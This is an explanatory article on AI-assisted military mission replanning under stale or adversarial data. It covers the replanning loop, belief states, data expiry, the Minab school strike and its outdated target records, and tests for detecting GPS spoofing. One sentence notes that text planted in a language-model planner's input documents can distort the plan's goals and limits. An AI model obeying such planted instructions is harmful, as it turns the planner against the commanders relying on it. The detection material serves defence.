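# Dynamic mission replanning with AI under incomplete or adversarial data

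## What mission replanning is and how the loop works

Mission replanning means revising a plan that people or vehicles are already carrying out. A mission plan assigns tasks, routes, times and resources to vehicles or units so that they reach a stated goal. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, uses a similar definition: the assignment of assets to prioritised targets and the routing of those assets to their destinations. Staffs have long revised such plans by hand when circumstances changed. Software now does some or all of this work, often with data that are old, incomplete or planted by an enemy.

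*The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) defines replanning in terms of automated planning, the branch of computer science concerned with finding sequences of actions. The definition starts with a problem P = ⟨I, G⟩, where I is the initial state of the world and G the goals, and a plan Π that solves it. When the world changes, the problem becomes P′ = ⟨I′, G′⟩. Replanning means finding a new plan Π′ that solves P′ subject to constraints, ψ, left by the old plan. If ψ is empty, the planner starts afresh. Otherwise, ψ may require the new plan to resemble the old one, so that people can check and explain the changes easily, or it may contain commitments that others have based on the old plan, each with a penalty for breaking it.

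In this definition, I′ is the true state of the world, which no fielded system has access to. Fielded systems instead use an operating picture, a current record of where everything is and what state it is in, built from sensors, reports and databases. Much of the difficulty of replanning comes from differences between the operating picture and the true state.

For example, a convoy has to cross a river, and its commander wants photographs of two bridges, A and B, before choosing one. The plan is for a single drone to reach bridge A at 10:00 and bridge B at 10:20, and to deliver both photographs before the commander decides at 10:45. A hostile air-defence vehicle that can shoot down the drone is moving around the area. When the drone takes off, the vehicle's last reported position is far to the east of both bridges.

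### One cycle of the loop

The cycle starts with reports. The drone transmits its position, speed and remaining battery, while scouts, radars and other units send their observations. A good report also includes its source and the time of the observation. At 09:50 a report arrives that the air-defence vehicle is standing beside bridge A.

Software or staff then merge the message into the operating picture. In a headquarters, each staff section keeps a "running estimate", which a War on the Rocks commentary describes as the mechanism for turning raw information into judgement a commander can use. Software uses a cruder method, matching the report to an object it already tracks and moving the symbol on the map. The next step receives the resulting picture of the present, which is usually tidier than the reports justified.

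Most new data make no difference to the plan, so the system has to decide whether to replan at all. In *Adaptive Long-range UAV Flight Planning using Monte Carlo Search Trees* (2026), the planner continuously receives the drone's current state and the latest model of its surroundings, and an event such as a new no-fly zone triggers replanning. In *LOMORO* (2025), where robots monitor moving targets, the software predicts when each target will break one of the mission's constraints. It replans only if that moment falls within a set horizon, which is long enough for a drone to intervene in time. For the bridges, the system can simply replan when the planned route comes within range of the air-defence vehicle. The planner receives the order to start, along with the picture and the goals.

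The planner returns a new plan. With the vehicle at A and the goals unchanged, the natural choice is to photograph B now and A later. Software or a staff officer then checks whether the battery will last, whether the new route stays outside the vehicle's range, and whether the photographs will still arrive by 10:45. If the plan passes, it goes to someone who can approve it or, in some arrangements, can only veto it within a set time.

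Finally, the system sends the plan out. The drone receives new waypoints, and the convoy learns that the photograph of B will come first. The U.S. Army's *ADRP 5-0* (2012), a planning manual since superseded, warned that plans serve little purpose if subordinates do not receive them in time. Its rule of thumb was that commanders use one third of the time before execution for their own planning and leave the rest to their subordinates.

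People also use a version of this loop. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, a commercial summary of Army doctrine, describes how leaders first compare the current situation with the order, then develop and refine acceptable courses of action, or candidate ways of carrying out the mission.

Suppose a scout saw the air-defence vehicle at 09:10, but his message was delayed in a relay for forty minutes. By 09:50 the vehicle has driven to bridge B. The merging software stamps the sighting with its time of arrival, so the picture still shows the vehicle at A. The trigger fires as designed, and the planner sends the drone to B, straight towards the vehicle. The new route passes the check because it is well clear of the vehicle's recorded position. The approving officer sees a map drawn from the same record, so the change looks sensible. The time of observation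 would have exposed the mistake, but it was lost at the second step. Under the old plan, the drone would at least have photographed A.

If the check and the approval both rely on the operating picture, they are not independent safeguards. They test the plan against the same error that produced it, so passing them increases confidence in the plan without providing new evidence. The new plan also determines where the drone's camera will point next. Because the drone turns away from A, it can't see that the vehicle has gone, and the false entry carries over into the next cycle.

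Errors can also prevent replanning. If the enemy jams the relay and no message arrives, the system's picture of the situation doesn't change, nothing triggers a replan, and the drone keeps following its current plan.

### Kinds of planner

Several kinds of software can do the planning. A mathematical optimiser represents the mission as variables (which vehicle goes where, and when), constraints such as battery life, and a quantity to maximise or minimise, then searches for the best values. The system in *PRO-SPECT* (2026), for example, plans for a drone that works with a ground vehicle. Before departure, it solves the whole problem under a cap on risk. Between the drone's tours, it re-solves part of the remaining problem with a risk budget adjusted so that the overall cap still holds. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the probabilities used to calculate the risk.

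A symbolic planner works from a logical description of the objects, the available actions, and the conditions and effects of each action, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In the bridge case, the action "photograph A" would require the drone to be at A and would produce a photograph of A. The planner looks for a chain of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. A hierarchical planner starts with one large task, such as inspecting the bridges, and splits it into smaller tasks using methods that experts wrote beforehand.

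Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by running simulated missions many times and rewarding good outcomes. Training is slow, but the finished policy reacts quickly. Scholl and colleagues compared learned routes through enemy air defences with an optimiser's routes and concluded that AI typically did worse than conventional optimisation, though it could respond better to a changing environment. In January 2024 they recommended using AI for a first reaction to pop-up threats. The software offers an updated flight plan in seconds rather than minutes, and operators use the time gained to work out a better one.

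Language-model agents are the newest approach. They take orders and reports in ordinary prose, use other software and write out a plan. Until recently, researchers had good reason to doubt that language models could plan at all. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models from three families on 360 newly generated PDDL tasks. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245, while the strongest conventional planner solved 234.

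That total is a limited guide to mission planning. Of the eight types of task, Rovers and Transport most resemble a vehicle mission. Gemini solved 16 of the 45 Rovers tasks and 30 of the 45 Transport tasks, while the same conventional planner solved 31 and 33. The tests also left out planning with times and numerical quantities, which mission plans need for deadlines and fuel. Language models do not guarantee valid plans, so Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with a separate validation program and discarded those that failed. The language models also needed large clusters of graphics processors, whereas the conventional planners typically finished within seconds on one processor core.

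Engineers can combine these methods. For instance, a language model can turn a written order into a formal problem, which an optimiser or symbolic planner then solves. Whichever methods they choose, a validator can confirm that the plan follows from the stated starting position, but not that the air-defence vehicle is actually at bridge A.

### What is in use in 2026

The most prominent current programme is Agent Network, a Pentagon project that applies AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, to battle management. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, listed it among seven "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January. The memorandum defined its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches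 Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reported that the project launched on 25 June and described agents that analyse operational data and recommend courses of action under human supervision.

The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners and Palantir and Lumbra as suppliers. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department said that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It promised rigorous testing but reported no test results.

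Some people inside the department see the wider spread of agents as an oversight problem. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that an intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network said tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026) cites an unnamed Pentagon source as saying that staff created more than 100,000 semi-autonomous agents within five weeks of getting a tool for building them. Those agents do many kinds of work, including drafting reports, and perhaps few are involved in mission planning.

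The Army's Next Generation Command and Control software, NGC2, provides something closer to a common operating picture. It is a shared base of data on which companies build applications for functions such as movement, fires and supply. Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reported in October that the software had reached soldiers in the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions and that delivery to I Corps, which covers the Indo-Pacific, was under way. Contracts and deliveries show that the Army is buying and fielding the software, but they are not evidence of how good the resulting plans are.

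Suppliers promise much more. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on the AI company Scale AI's website, Tadross and Jonker (2026) describe "living plans" that "self-heal as the battlefield changes", meaning a loop that runs continuously and repairs the plan whenever the picture of the battlefield changes. The product grows out of the company's Thunderforge planning project, and they write about it in the future tense: agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight. The post doesn't report any trial in which a plan repaired itself, or explain how such a plan would handle a false report.

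Some replanning tools only offer options, and the existing plan stays in force until a person chooses another. According to the department's description, Agent Network belongs in this group. So do COA-GPT, a research system that drafts courses of action with a language model, and the Air Force's DASH experiments. Other systems change the plan themselves, as the simulated drone in *Integrated Exploration-Aware UAV Route Optimization and Path Planning* (2026) did repeatedly. Events triggered an average of 46.3 replanning evaluations per mission, and the software accepted an average of 18.4 new routes after testing how much information each was likely to yield.

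The boundary between advising and acting can move with experience. Army Cyber Command is introducing agents to run, defend and attack networks, but still keeps a person in the loop for all such work. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, described a case-by-case review in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For each task, a task force considers whether the agent may act alone or a person still has to review the work. Limiting a tool to advice prevents it from turning the drone round unasked, but protects less against inaccurate information, since every option the commander sees may place the air-defence vehicle at the wrong bridge.

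### What faster updating does to errors

These programmes explicitly aim for speed. The Department of War declared in its January memorandum that "speed wins", ordered cycle-time metrics for every pace-setting project, and accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department now wants tools for tracking space and missile threats that display data within five seconds of its arrival, and ideally within two, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026).

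There is decent evidence that replanning promptly helps. *Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026) describes simulated missions in which a drone had to visit ten areas and reach a road network to recharge, with at most 90 seconds of planned flight per sortie. The simulations included wind gusts and satellite-positioning noise, and the drone flew 15 per cent slower than the plan assumed. Replanning cut the rate of energy-margin violations from 83.33 to 20 per cent and the average deviation rate from 14.3 to 1.43 per cent.

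But the disturbances in that experiment involved no deception. The drone ran late, its measurements showed roughly how late, and so each new cycle started from a better estimate than the last. An enemy can feed the system false data. The commentary in War on the Rocks points to decoy formations and spoofed signals, which are false transmissions that look authentic. It warns that a headquarters that has cut too many of its human analysts may just become very efficient at processing a corrupted picture. In *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026), Lt. Col. Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division praised NGC2, saying that the commander now gets "the rawest, most up-to-date data". Up-to-date data removes the forty-minute delay, but raw data may not have been checked yet.

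In the river example, if a relay had passed on every sighting within five seconds, the drone would have received the report that the air-defence vehicle was leaving bridge A and would have stayed away from bridge B. But the relay would have passed on a message forged by the enemy just as quickly, and the drone would have flown to B.

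## Planning from old and missing data

The drone in the river example flew towards danger because the software dated a sighting by its time of arrival. Engineers measure this kind of staleness as the age of information, which is the current time minus the time of observation:

age = t − u

Here t is the current time and u is the observation time of the newest available report. The newest report is the one with the most recent observation, regardless of when it arrived. The scout's report was already forty minutes old when it arrived.

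The data's age grows until a newer observation arrives, then drops to that observation's delay. If a scout reports every ten minutes over a link with a two-minute delay, the latest data is between two and twelve minutes old, and seven minutes old on average. Cutting the delay to five seconds brings the average down to about five minutes. The scout has to look more often to lower it further. The Department of War wants tools that display data within five seconds of arrival, but this doesn't limit the data's age, because the five seconds are counted from arrival.

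Relays are only one way to lose the time of observation. Messages can arrive out of order, and software that keeps whichever came in last will then replace a 09:45 sighting with one from 09:30. Another headquarters may pass on the same sighting under its own date, so one old observation looks like two that agree. An analyst can write an assessment today from satellite photographs of 2013, which gives thirteen-year-old observations a current date. Copying a database to a new system can stamp every record with the date of the copy. To catch these errors, software needs provenance, the record of where an item came from, when someone observed it and what happened to it afterwards.

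### What happens between observations

A sighting gives the vehicle's position at one moment. If the air-defence vehicle can drive at up to 40 km/h, then five minutes after a sighting it could be anywhere within 3.3 km, a circle of about 35 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so after twenty minutes the radius is 13.3 km and the area is about 559 square kilometres. At forty minutes, the age of the scout's report, the circle covers about 2,230 square kilometres and includes both bridges, but the map showed only one symbol, beside bridge A.

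The circle contains every position the vehicle could have reached, but some of those positions are much more likely than others. A belief state assigns a probability to each possible position, given everything observed so far. Software updates it in two steps. The prediction step uses a model of how the vehicle moves to spread the probability outwards from each position. When a report comes in, the correction step multiplies each position's probability by the chance of receiving that report if the vehicle were there, then rescales the results to add up to one. Without reports, only the prediction step runs, and the probability spreads over more and more ground.

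The result depends heavily on the model of movement. If the designers assume that the driver picks a new direction at random every minute, most of the movement cancels out, and the typical distance from the starting point after twenty minutes is only about 3 km. But a driver who heads straight for bridge B at full speed covers 13.3 km in that time, and the belief state gives almost no probability to his actual location. Terrain can narrow the possibilities much more safely. A heavy vehicle may have to keep to the roads, and it can cross the river only at a bridge or ford.

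### Nothing reported and nothing there

Operating pictures usually show reported objects, so unsearched ground can look as empty as ground that a scout has searched. A lack of reports is reassuring only if a report would probably have arrived had a vehicle been there.

Suppose the belief state gives a 50 per cent probability that the vehicle is at bridge A. A scout is watching the bridge and would notice the vehicle nine times in ten, and the relay delivers 95 per cent of his messages. No sighting arrives. If p is the probability before the silence and d the chance that a sighting would have got through, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

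p′ = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With d at 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, silence lowers the probability that the vehicle is at A from 50 to about 13 per cent. If jamming cuts delivery to 10 per cent of messages, d falls to 0.09 and silence lowers the probability only to about 48 per cent. If nobody was watching the bridge, d is zero and the probability stays at 50 per cent. A planner that treats every empty part of the map as safe in effect sets d to one everywhere.

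A missing message can also be a bad sign. Suppose the scout sends a message every few minutes whether or not he sees anything, and the vehicle travels with a jammer that blocks nine out of ten messages sent from nearby. Without jamming, the relay loses one message in twenty. If a message does not arrive, the probability that the vehicle is at A rises from 50 to about 95 per cent. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because the cause of the gap is related to what the missing report would have contained.

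Regular messages such as "looked at 09:48, saw nothing" help software tell an empty bridge from a dead radio. They also use bandwidth and give the enemy more transmissions to locate, so a scout close to the enemy may have good reason to stay silent. In that case, the planner should leave the bridge marked as unknown.

### Expiry times and decaying confidence

Keeping a full belief state for every object takes a lot of computing. A simpler safeguard is to give each record an expiry time, after which the planner may no longer rely on it. The right time depends on the type of object and on how much error the plan can tolerate. If the drone's route stays 5 km outside the air-defence vehicle's range, the vehicle can cover that distance in seven and a half minutes at 40 km/h, so the planner can't rely on an older sighting to support the route. Soldiers on foot, moving at 5 km/h, would need an hour.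 A bridge doesn't move, but a flood or an explosion can destroy it in moments, so its expiry time should reflect how often floods and explosions happen in the area.

When a vehicle's record expires, the software should change the entry from "at bridge A" to "somewhere within this circle" and keep enlarging the circle. It must not delete the record. If the vehicle's symbol disappears after seven and a half minutes, the planner will treat the ground around bridge A as clear, which is worse than using the old position.

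Expiry also creates a sharp edge: a record counts fully at seven minutes and not at all at eight. Designers can instead let confidence decline with age. A common form uses a half-life, h:

p(t) = b + (p₀ − b) × 2^(−t/h)

Here p₀ is the probability at the time of observation, t is the observation's age, and b is the probability the planner would assume without any sighting. Suppose the scout was 95 per cent sure that the vehicle was at A, b is 10 per cent and the half-life is ten minutes. After forty minutes, the probability that the vehicle is still at A is about 15 per cent. It declines towards b instead of zero because an old sighting at A is no evidence that A is now empty.

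The same method works for buildings, with years in place of minutes. If 2 per cent of buildings changed their use each year (an invented rate), a correct record would have about an 82 per cent chance of still being correct after ten years. Of 1,000 such records, about 180 would then be wrong.

### Blocking plans that rest on expired facts

Software can enforce expiry times by listing the facts on which each plan depends, along with their times of observation, and refusing to release the plan if any of them has expired. It should calculate each fact's age at the time the plan will rely on it. Suppose an officer approves a route at 09:50 based on a vehicle sighting from 09:46, and the drone reaches the area at 10:05. At approval the sighting is four minutes old, within the limit of seven and a half minutes. By the time the drone arrives, it is nineteen minutes old, and the vehicle may have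 moved nearly 13 km. The plan needs a newer sighting on the way or a much wider margin.

A rule against planning from expired data needs an exception, because some missions are urgent enough to justify using old data. The safest exception covers one fact at a time, with a record of who allowed it and why. An exception for a whole list of facts removes the protection just when staff are busiest. Very short expiry times can have the same effect, because people who have to override the rule for nearly every plan will soon do it without checking.

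### Which records to refresh first

No military can keep every record current, so staff have to choose which to check first. Starting with the oldest is simple, but it ignores how much harm an error would do. A better method is to multiply the probability that a record is wrong by the harm of relying on it in a plan, then divide by the time needed to check it. The resulting order depends on whose harm the staff count. If they consider only threats to their own forces, missile launchers will come before almost any building.

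Fixed sites can drop out of the ranking if designers assume that buildings do not change and set their rate of change to zero. The records then never expire or lose confidence. The assumption may even seem correct, because records that nobody checks show no changes. But a building can become a clinic or a school without moving, so its record needs one date for the coordinates and another for the use.

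Checking fixed sites also takes relatively little work, because the results last, whereas a launcher may move an hour after an analyst finds it. Checking each of 1,000 buildings once a year means about three checks a day.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account of the planning is a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The planners' records listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the Iranian force whose naval compound was next door. The air campaign began at 9.45 local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45, according to Amnesty International's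 *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

Counts of the dead range from about 150 to nearly 200. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said the strike killed 150 students (Reuters, 2026). Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in all, and CNN has reported nearly 200 dead. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who said nobody outside the Iranian regime had confirmed the number, but Drop Site's interviews have since provided a separate basis for a count.

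The military classification may once have been right. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in the same compound. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that builders put up an inner wall separating the two sometime between February and September 2016, and that the school gained a separate entrance with no security post. The Los Angeles Times reports that a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. By December 2025, satellite images showed dozens of people playing in the schoolyard, according to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*, a Greek account of CNN's reporting.

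At least one American analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, logged remarks about them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which planners use to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

The Decoder cites the New York Times as saying that the planners' imagery was seven years old, while CNN's sources said much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. An image from 2019 should already have shown the wall and the pitch. One possible explanation is that someone added newer images to the file but kept the classification from the older ones. If so, the date of the latest image would have made the classification look more current than it was. Separate dates for the building's position and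 use would have shown that the classification was older.

### The warnings and the rush for targets

The military's own systems showed that the data were old. Aydogan (2026), reporting on CNN's 7 July article for the Turkish agency Anadolu, describes alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that information needed to be verified again. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* identifies the two databases involved as the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and its intended AI-based replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). 袁 (2026), reporting on the CNN article for China's Xinhua agency in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, writes that both databases made clear that users had to update information on Iranian targets before using it.

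Adding a site to the strike list also required a senior officer's approval, LiFO reports. Senior commanders approved strikes despite the warnings. A later CNN article by Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two sources who gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

Commanders could set these warnings aside, and the warnings may also have been too general to help much. If a large share of the target records were ten years old, a warning about age would have done little to distinguish the school from the other sites. The analyst's note was much more useful because it recorded that this particular site had changed. Linking the two systems could have turned a routine warning into a specific reason to remove the target.

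The planners had little time to look for such reasons. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. Analysts updated their information on mobile and higher-threat targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left fixed sites largely unverified.

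That order made sense for protecting US forces from an immediate response, since launchers and aircraft move and can shoot back, but less sense for avoiding mistaken strikes. Checking the fixed sites also seems to have been feasible. By a rough calculation, at one hour per site, nine analysts working eight hours a day could compare 1,000 sites with recent images in about two weeks. Formally updating each record might take much longer, but even a quick look at the 2018 image would have revealed a playground.

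### The role of Maven

Much of the list passed through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs to help commanders find targets and coordinate operations. People involved in the Pentagon's review told the Los Angeles Times that before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the work of preparing proposed target lists, which used to take hours. The Minab site was entered into Maven with its classification uncorrected and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude model, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. This doesn't establish that Claude selected the school.

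Officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. The officials' account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's, in which commanders bypassed such warnings. Perhaps different people were using different systems, or the databases' warnings did not carry over into Maven, but nobody has published enough about the software to say.

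Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government had primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but said that users of such tools often develop an understanding that differs from the contract. This supports Palantir's position on liability, but it also shows how data can go unchecked, because the staff thought the software was checking it while Palantir considered this the government's job.

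After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter, who said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Such functions could have caught the error at Minab only with access to the 2019 note or suitable images.

The Pentagon had also weakened a check that did not depend on Maven. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent overall, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No one on the team reviewed the school site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and they included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. A reviewer using fresh sources might have noticed the school without seeing the analyst's note, though officials could not say whether a review would have been enough.

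### What the evidence supports

Satellite images support the history of the site, and Palantir replied on the record. Most of what is known about decisions inside the US military comes from unnamed officials, including the accounts of the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings, the order in which analysts refreshed targets and the reliance on Maven. CNN had three sources for the warnings. The Los Angeles Times account draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who said they could share only limited information.

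The claim that planners used old data has the broadest support. In March, Reuters and *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) each cited two sources for it, although some of these may be the same people. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, but according to WBOI, NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible. President Trump conceded in July that old intelligence might have played a part, but doubted that anyone could ever establish what had happened.

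The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed to do so at Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property.

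The failure at Minab was in the planning data. None of these accounts describes software that changed a plan already under way. Staff prepared the target list before the war, senior officers approved it, and the missiles struck about an hour after the campaign began. An automatic replanner connected to the same database would have received the same wrong classification, and running it more often would not have corrected the entry.

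The lessons were also slow to reach the people still planning strikes. Cohen reported in July that Central Command had limited access to the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although sources thought the material could help commanders avoid further mistakes. The Pentagon also had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for its usual in-depth review after a strike. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review.

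Hegseth promised in March to share the investigation's findings. The investigating officer reportedly submitted an initial version to Central Command in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the US midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing and there were no updates to announce. Both chambers of Congress were considering measures to force the report's release. News coverage up to 4 December 2026 contained no sign that the Pentagon had published the findings.

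## Detecting false data before it changes the plan

The record behind the Minab strike was wrong because nobody had updated it. An enemy can also plant errors, and will choose ones that do damage and look ordinary. Expiry times don't catch these errors, since a forged report may be only a second old. The planner needs other ways to judge whether a report is likely to be true.

### Where false data enter

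Most vehicles find their position by satellite navigation, such as GPS. The signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so a transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). If spoofing makes the drone's receiver place it 3 km from its true position, a route that stays clear of the air-defence vehicle on the map may pass within that vehicle's range, and the planned arrival time at bridge A will also be wrong.

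Crews usually notice jamming at once, because their systems stop receiving signals. Spoofing can take longer to notice, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) rates it as the greater safety risk. No cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing.

Sensor tracks are another source of false data. A track is the system's running estimate of where one object is and how it is moving, built from repeated observations. False tracks and decoys distort decisions about threats and targets, such as which bridge to avoid or where to send the only camera. An inflatable launcher is a difficult case because its position is accurate and only its label is wrong. Spoofed navigation can also create false tracks, because aircraft broadcast their own positions to controllers and other aircraft. EASA lists corrupted broadcasts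 among the effects of interference.

A friendly vehicle under enemy control can send messages that distort the assignment of tasks. For example, if the planner assigns the job of photographing bridge A to whichever drone reports that it is closest, a compromised drone can claim the job and never do it.

When a language model does the planning, text planted in its input documents can distort the plan's goals and limits as well as the facts behind it.

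### How common navigation interference is

Civil aviation publishes the best figures on GPS interference. Latvia's air navigation service recorded 26 cases in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии стало меньше помех GPS, но проблема по-прежнему остаётся масштабной* (2026). It recorded 510 in the first five months of 2026, 4.5 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025.

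IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, uses data recorded by aircraft rather than crew reports. GPS signal losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is only slightly higher, at 57.1.

In both series, interference appears to have levelled off at a high rate. But EASA concluded in July 2026 that its severity, intensity and sophistication had all increased. This may be partly because a count of lost signals mostly measures jamming. IATA was still developing a way to identify spoofing in its flight data. In its separate collection of incident reports, reports of spoofing rose 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025 and reports of jamming rose 67 per cent, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. However, reports also increase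 when crews learn what to look for.

Totals from different bodies are hard to compare. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, recorded 36,253 interference events worldwide between January 2023 and September 2024. TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* reports that governments around the Baltic told ICAO that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in their region in the first four months of 2025, and 27.4 per cent of flights there in April.

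GPS interference also occurs far from any fighting. ioplus' *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 GPS was disrupted on about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands for about twenty minutes, and that Dutch air traffic control considered jamming the likely cause. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future.

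In IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers often took more than thirty minutes to recover after the aircraft left the affected area. A planner that resumes using the receiver's position as soon as a drone leaves a jammed zone may therefore still be using a false position.

### Comparing a report with its prediction

The standard consistency test starts with a prediction. The software has an estimate of the drone's position, speed and heading one second ago, so it can calculate roughly where the drone should be now. It subtracts this prediction from the new measurement and compares the difference with the size of ordinary errors:

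d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ)

Here z is the measured position, ẑ is the predicted position, and S is the covariance matrix of their difference, which describes how much the two normally disagree in each direction. S accounts for errors in both the prediction and the measurement. Scaling by S makes a 10 m gap count for more with a precise sensor than with a rough one.

If the errors on the two axes are independent and have the same standard deviation, σ, the formula becomes:

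d² = (Δx² + Δy²) / σ²

When nothing is wrong and the errors follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The chance that it exceeds a threshold T is then e^(−T/2). Setting that chance to 1 per cent gives T = −2 ln(0.01), or 9.21. With a standard deviation of 5 m on each axis, the test rejects any position more than 5 × √9.21, or about 15 m, from the prediction. A position 12 m away has a d² of 5.76 and passes, while one 20 m away has a d² of 16 and fails.

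*A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (2019) uses this kind of test to detect spoofing of a drone. According to *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019), a measurement that passes has given too little evidence of an attack, which is different from evidence that there is no attack. A failure is significant evidence of an error, which could come from an attack or a broken sensor.

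The test also becomes weaker when the prediction is poor. If jamming cuts off the receiver long enough for the standard deviation to grow to 50 m, the limit grows to about 152 m. The test is therefore weakest for the first positions after an outage, when there is most reason to suspect them. A designer can require the receiver's positions to be consistent with other sensors for a period before the planner uses them again.

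The predicted area for an enemy vehicle may cover many square kilometres, so the statistical test rejects very few reports. A physical limit can still help. If the air-defence vehicle has a top speed of 40 km/h and is reported 30 km from where it was seen twenty minutes earlier, it would have had to travel at 90 km/h. Either one of the sightings is wrong or there are two vehicles. The planner shouldn't assume that the newer report is the false one.

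### Slow drift

A spoofer may shift the false position gradually, so that each measurement lies close to the prediction and passes the test. The software corrects its estimate with each accepted measurement, so the next prediction starts from a slightly false position and the gap between prediction and measurement stays small. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) simulates a ship's reported position sliding sideways at 20 m per minute. The position moves only a third of a metre each second, far below a 15 m limit, but after half an hour it is 600 m out.

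A cumulative test adds up small differences that point the same way. The usual version, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), updates a running total with each measurement:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

In this formula, zₙ is the latest difference, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary noise. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit, h. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026), which examines spoofed time signals, calculates the delay for a steady shift z by dividing h by z − k, rounding down and adding one measurement. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, a steady shift of one standard deviation raises the alarm after 11 measurements. A shift of 0.6 standard deviations raises it after 51, and a shift of 0.5 or less never does.

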